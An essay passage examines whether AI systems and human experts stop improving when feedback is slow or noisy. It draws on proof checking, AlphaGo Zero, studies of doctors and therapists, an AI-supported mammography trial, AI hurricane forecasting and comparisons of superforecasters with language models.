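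In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that producing checked proofs isn't the same as doing mathematics. They argue that mathematicians come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and simplifying its proof, and that a flood of unreadable papers will use up the limited attention available for this. They also raise the problem of specification. Lean proves exactly the statement someone gives it, which may not be the one mathematicians meant.

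The specification problem is real but often manageable. The formal statement of the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis is only nine lines long, so people can check it without reading the 199-page paper. The objection about understanding is stronger. No program can score how much a proof explains or how interesting a new question is, so exact feedback covers only part of a mathematician's expertise. Models could be superhuman at finding proofs but much less impressive at other parts of the work.

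### Do the machines' curves flatten too?

AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed much as a person's does. Within three days it passed the version that beat Lee Sedol. It then gained roughly 60 rating points a day until day 21, when it reached about 4,800, and about 20 a day over the next 19 days. The feedback stayed equally exact throughout, so the slowdown can't have come from bad feedback, but from a stronger player having fewer and subtler mistakes left to correct.

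The level a program reaches depends partly on the size of its network and how far it searches, both of which engineers can increase. But no program can do better than perfect play. Computers have already worked out the result of perfect play for chess positions with seven pieces or fewer and stored it in tables. Nobody knows how close today's programs are to perfect play from the opening position. Elo ratings don't measure this, because they depend on the strength of a program's opponents.

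Counts of solved mathematics problems will flatten as the lists run out, even if the models are still improving. At 32 solutions every six months, djbinder's list of 100 problems would run out in about another year.

The problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve are more informative than the ones it solved. It made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the 4,000, but a failure after a few hours of computing is weak evidence of a limit. The weaker Riemann result didn't come from the standard procedure, so a different approach or more computing may lead to progress on other problems too.

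Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A better learner could settle many more individual equations, but no amount of memory, speed or practice would produce a method that works for all of them.

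## Where feedback is slow or noisy: medicine, weather and politics

While a mathematician can find an error in a Lean proof the same day, a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may never find out, because some patients recover despite the drug and others would have died anyway. Much of medicine and politics does not meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, unequivocal feedback, and people in those fields often stop improving early. Machines will stop improving at the same point if the missing feedback doesn't exist anywhere, but they may get further if it exists in records that rarely reach the person who made the decision.

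### Doctors' years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 comparisons of doctors' experience with their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no better on the rest. Only one comparison favoured experienced doctors on every measure. A study of 39,007 heart attack patients, one of the strongest in the review, found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had left medical school.

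All 12 studies of doctors' knowledge found that it declined with age or experience. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in aspirin and other drugs that trials had shown to save lives after a heart attack, and less likely to believe in routine lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors acquire a "toolkit" during training and don't update it regularly. But the younger doctors had trained when medicine was paying more attention to trials, so they may not fall behind as much as they age.

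Later research is more favourable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed 63 newer comparisons. Experience was associated with better care on at least some measures in 27, no difference in 22 and worse care in 14. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found that older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, while limited evidence from non-surgical care favoured younger doctors. Weak surgeons may give up operating sooner, so the surgical finding doesn't prove that surgeons keep improving.

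Still, feedback could explain the difference. A surgeon who cuts a blood vessel finds out at once. But suppose a drug reduces deaths after a heart attack from 10% to 8%. A doctor who treats 50 such patients a year should expect five deaths without the drug and four with it, and chance alone typically changes the number by about two. Only a trial with thousands of patients can show that the drug works, so a doctor who doesn't hear about the trial won't learn that from practice.

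Machines don't have to fall behind in this way, because developers can put the latest guidelines in a model's context window. But the model might still favour an older treatment that dominated its training text, as models did with familiar riddles.

### Therapists who could see their scores

Comparing older and younger doctors at one moment can't show how any individual changes. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre for almost five years on average and nearly 18 at most. Before every session, their 6,591 patients filled in a 45-item form about their symptoms, relationships, and work or studies.

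The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations during therapy, about as much as in clinical trials. But this improvement shrank by 0.012 for each year of the therapist's experience, which means roughly one fewer success per 148 patients with each added year. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were and how long they stayed in treatment. About 39% of the therapists improved with experience. Experienced therapists also had slightly fewer patients drop out after the first session or two.

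FORRT's replication record *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* lists a 2022 study by Germer and colleagues that mostly found no link between therapists' experience and their results. The safest conclusion is that therapists on average don't improve with experience, rather than that they get worse.

A simple lack of feedback can't explain this, because the therapists could see their patients' scores throughout. But a therapist can't learn from a poor score what to do differently. The scores were also very noisy. Improvement varied between patients with a standard deviation of 1.1, so to detect the effect of a technique that added 0.1, a therapist would need almost a thousand patients treated with the technique and as many treated without it. The therapists had 39 patients each on average.

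Together, the therapists had enough patients for that comparison. A program with their combined records could find a useful technique that no therapist could find alone, but only if those records included the techniques each therapist used.

Better use of feedback may help people too. In another 2016 study, Goldberg and different colleagues found slow improvement at an agency that combined regular review of patients' results with deliberate practice. The study covered one agency and had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the improvement.

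### Four hundred years of mammograms

Radiologists who check mammograms for breast cancer get good feedback on only some of their decisions. If they call a woman back, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer, but if they clear her, they may hear nothing, even if a tumour appears a year later. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* thought that following up their own cases could matter as much as reading many cases.

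*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* gives some support to this. Among 21 radiologists, neither years of experience nor the number of mammograms read each year affected accuracy. Those who got feedback were better at correctly identifying women without cancer but no better at finding cancers. With so few radiologists, something other than feedback may explain the difference.

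*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In one group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

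| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers between screenings could easily be due to chance. The interim analysis *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found that using AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

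Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless. In the interim analysis, screening found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, and 22 of those were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. But screening with AI also caught a larger share of the invasive cancers, so harmless tumours can't account for the whole gain.

The trial shows that two radiologists working without AI had not reached the limit of what a mammogram can reveal. It did not measure how well the program would do alone, because radiologists made the decisions in both groups.

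The program had learned from far more confirmed cases than a radiologist ever sees. Lång and colleagues report that its developers used over 200,000 examinations, including more than 10,000 cancers with biopsy results. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the detection rate in the group without AI, a radiologist reading 5,000 a year would see about 25 cancers and would need almost 400 years to see 10,000.

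The difference is even greater for mistakes. The developers also marked visible tumours that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms. A radiologist who does 5,000 readings a year will clear about nine women who develop cancer before their next screening. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20% to 30% of such cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. The radiologist can therefore learn from about two clear mistakes a year, and only if someone reports them back.

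### A day's gain in hurricane forecasting

Weather forecasters get much better feedback than doctors because they find out within days whether they were right, but they too had room to improve. Conventional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, while Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from records of past weather. James Franklin, a hurricane forecasting specialist, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

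According to Google DeepMind (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An improvement of that size usually takes about a decade.

Results against official forecasts were more modest at first. The National Hurricane Center (2026), the American agency that issues those forecasts, found that its forecasts of storms' paths in the 2025 Atlantic season were more accurate than their five-year average at every range and beat most models. DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecasts at short range, which The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* gives as 12 to 72 hours.

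Forecasts of a storm's strength had often stagnated while forecasts of its path improved. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 DeepMind's model made the best forecasts of strength for most periods, better than the official ones.

The model's lead then grew for storms' paths but not for their strength. Michael Lowry's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) covers the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's path forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days. Its strength forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and a method that combines several models did best.

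The official forecasters can look at the model's output before they decide, so these aren't contests between people and a machine. The ranking also depends on a small number of storms (only 13 in the Atlantic in 2025), so a few unusual ones could change it.

Even so, the gain is evidence about the limit of predictability, because better measurements of the atmosphere didn't produce it. In the earlier example of a temperature forecast, where errors double every two days, gaining an extra day is equivalent to making the initial measurements about 30% more precise. If a better model can add a day without that precision, earlier forecasts had not reached the limit set by the measurements. The stagnation in forecasts of strength was therefore at least partly a plateau. The old models fell at least a day short of what the measurements allowed, but these results don't show how much further forecasts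 could improve.

### How to score a political forecast

Political forecasters often avoid feedback by being vague. If someone says that a war "could" break out, no outcome can prove them wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock therefore asked 284 experts for numerical probabilities over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

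Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which mostly amateur volunteers answered questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. His team called the best of them superforecasters. It scored everyone with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

2·(p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has an 80% chance of happening:

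| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The forecaster who gives the true probability gets the lowest Brier score on average. For events like this, that average is 0.32, which is the irreducible error, and nobody can expect to score lower without further information.

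According to Sotala, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, and 0.07 in the second year (lower is better). Someone who always gave the true probability would average 0.37 on events that were about 75% certain, 0.25 on events that were 85% certain and 0.07 on events that were 96% certain. If the superforecasters had just been lucky in the first year, they should have done worse in the second. But the questions changed, so better forecasting may not explain all of the improvement.

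Sotala also mentions a claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. The claim rests on what an unnamed participant told a newspaper columnist, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

### From superforecasters to machines

Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects they were asked about. Sotala gives the example of Bill Flack, who had to forecast whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether polonium could survive in a body for several years, and concluded that it could. He then listed ways it might have got there. Israel could have poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian enemy could have done it, or someone could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each possibility raised the chance of a positive test and gave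 him something specific to investigate.

Sotala infers that an AI could use the same method and go further. A person who investigates one possibility may lose track of the others, while an AI could start a separate process for each and combine the results. This advantage is plausible, but it helps only while there is more to find out. If the outcome depends on a decision that a president hasn't made yet, a thousand processes may give no better answer than ten. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that forecasters can predict political events with reasonable accuracy up to about a year ahead, but that their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years.

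ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

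Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at this kind of forecasting. The 2025 scores support this only weakly, because the models were still improving and developers have since released much stronger ones. To refute the prediction, a model would have to clearly beat skilled people, preferably teams of them with simple tools.

A small lead in forecasting accuracy would take time to establish. If the gap between two forecasters' scores typically varies by 0.2 from question to question, detecting an average lead of 0.02 clearly takes about 400 questions. Researchers can ask all 400 on the same day, but they can't score the forecasts until the outcomes are known.

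### Experiments that can't be hurried

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which is slow however fast the learner thinks. Sotala replies that recorded data can supply much of the feedback. The mammography trial supports both points. The program learned from cancers that doctors had already found, so its developers didn't have to wait for new patients to fall ill. But testing whether the program helped took almost five years. The first women joined in April 2021 and the last in December 2022, and the researchers then needed at least two years to see who developed cancer between screenings. They published the result in January 2026.

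A faster computer would have saved very little of that time. The trial achieved its main aim of ruling out that AI made cancers between screenings at least 20% more common, but it was too small to show whether AI makes them rarer. They were 12% less common in the AI group, and the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the real reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 600,000 women to show it clearly. The researchers could answer easier questions sooner, and in August 2023, well over two years before these results, they reported how many cancers screening had found.

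Records can replace experiments better for some questions than for others. Developers of a hurricane model can train it on some past seasons and test it on others, because a forecast doesn't change where the storm goes. Medical records are harder to learn from, because doctors choose who gets each treatment.

Suppose a drug has no effect. Among 1,000 severely ill patients, 20% die, and among 1,000 mildly ill patients, 5% die. Doctors give the drug to 800 of the severely ill and 200 of the mildly ill. Of the 1,000 people who took it, 170 die, compared with 80 of the 1,000 who didn't, so the drug appears to double the risk of death. A learner with data on how ill each patient was can correct for this. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, more computing power won't help, but a trial that assigns the drug at random will.

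Quick feedback can also mislead. Lidocaine prevented some dangerous heart rhythms, which doctors could see on a monitor, so they had good reason to think it was working. But trials that counted deaths showed that routine use didn't save lives.

Sotala's reply is therefore strongest when the answer is already in the records and no one person could have gathered enough of them, as with mammograms. Hibbard's claim is strongest for anything new, such as a drug that nobody has taken, because there are no records to learn from. Machines could still speed up such research by choosing better drugs to test and helping researchers run more trials at once. Ten five-year trials take 50 years one after another but only five side by side, if there are enough patients. But if the next drug's design depends on those results, its trial can't start until they arrive and will take another five years.
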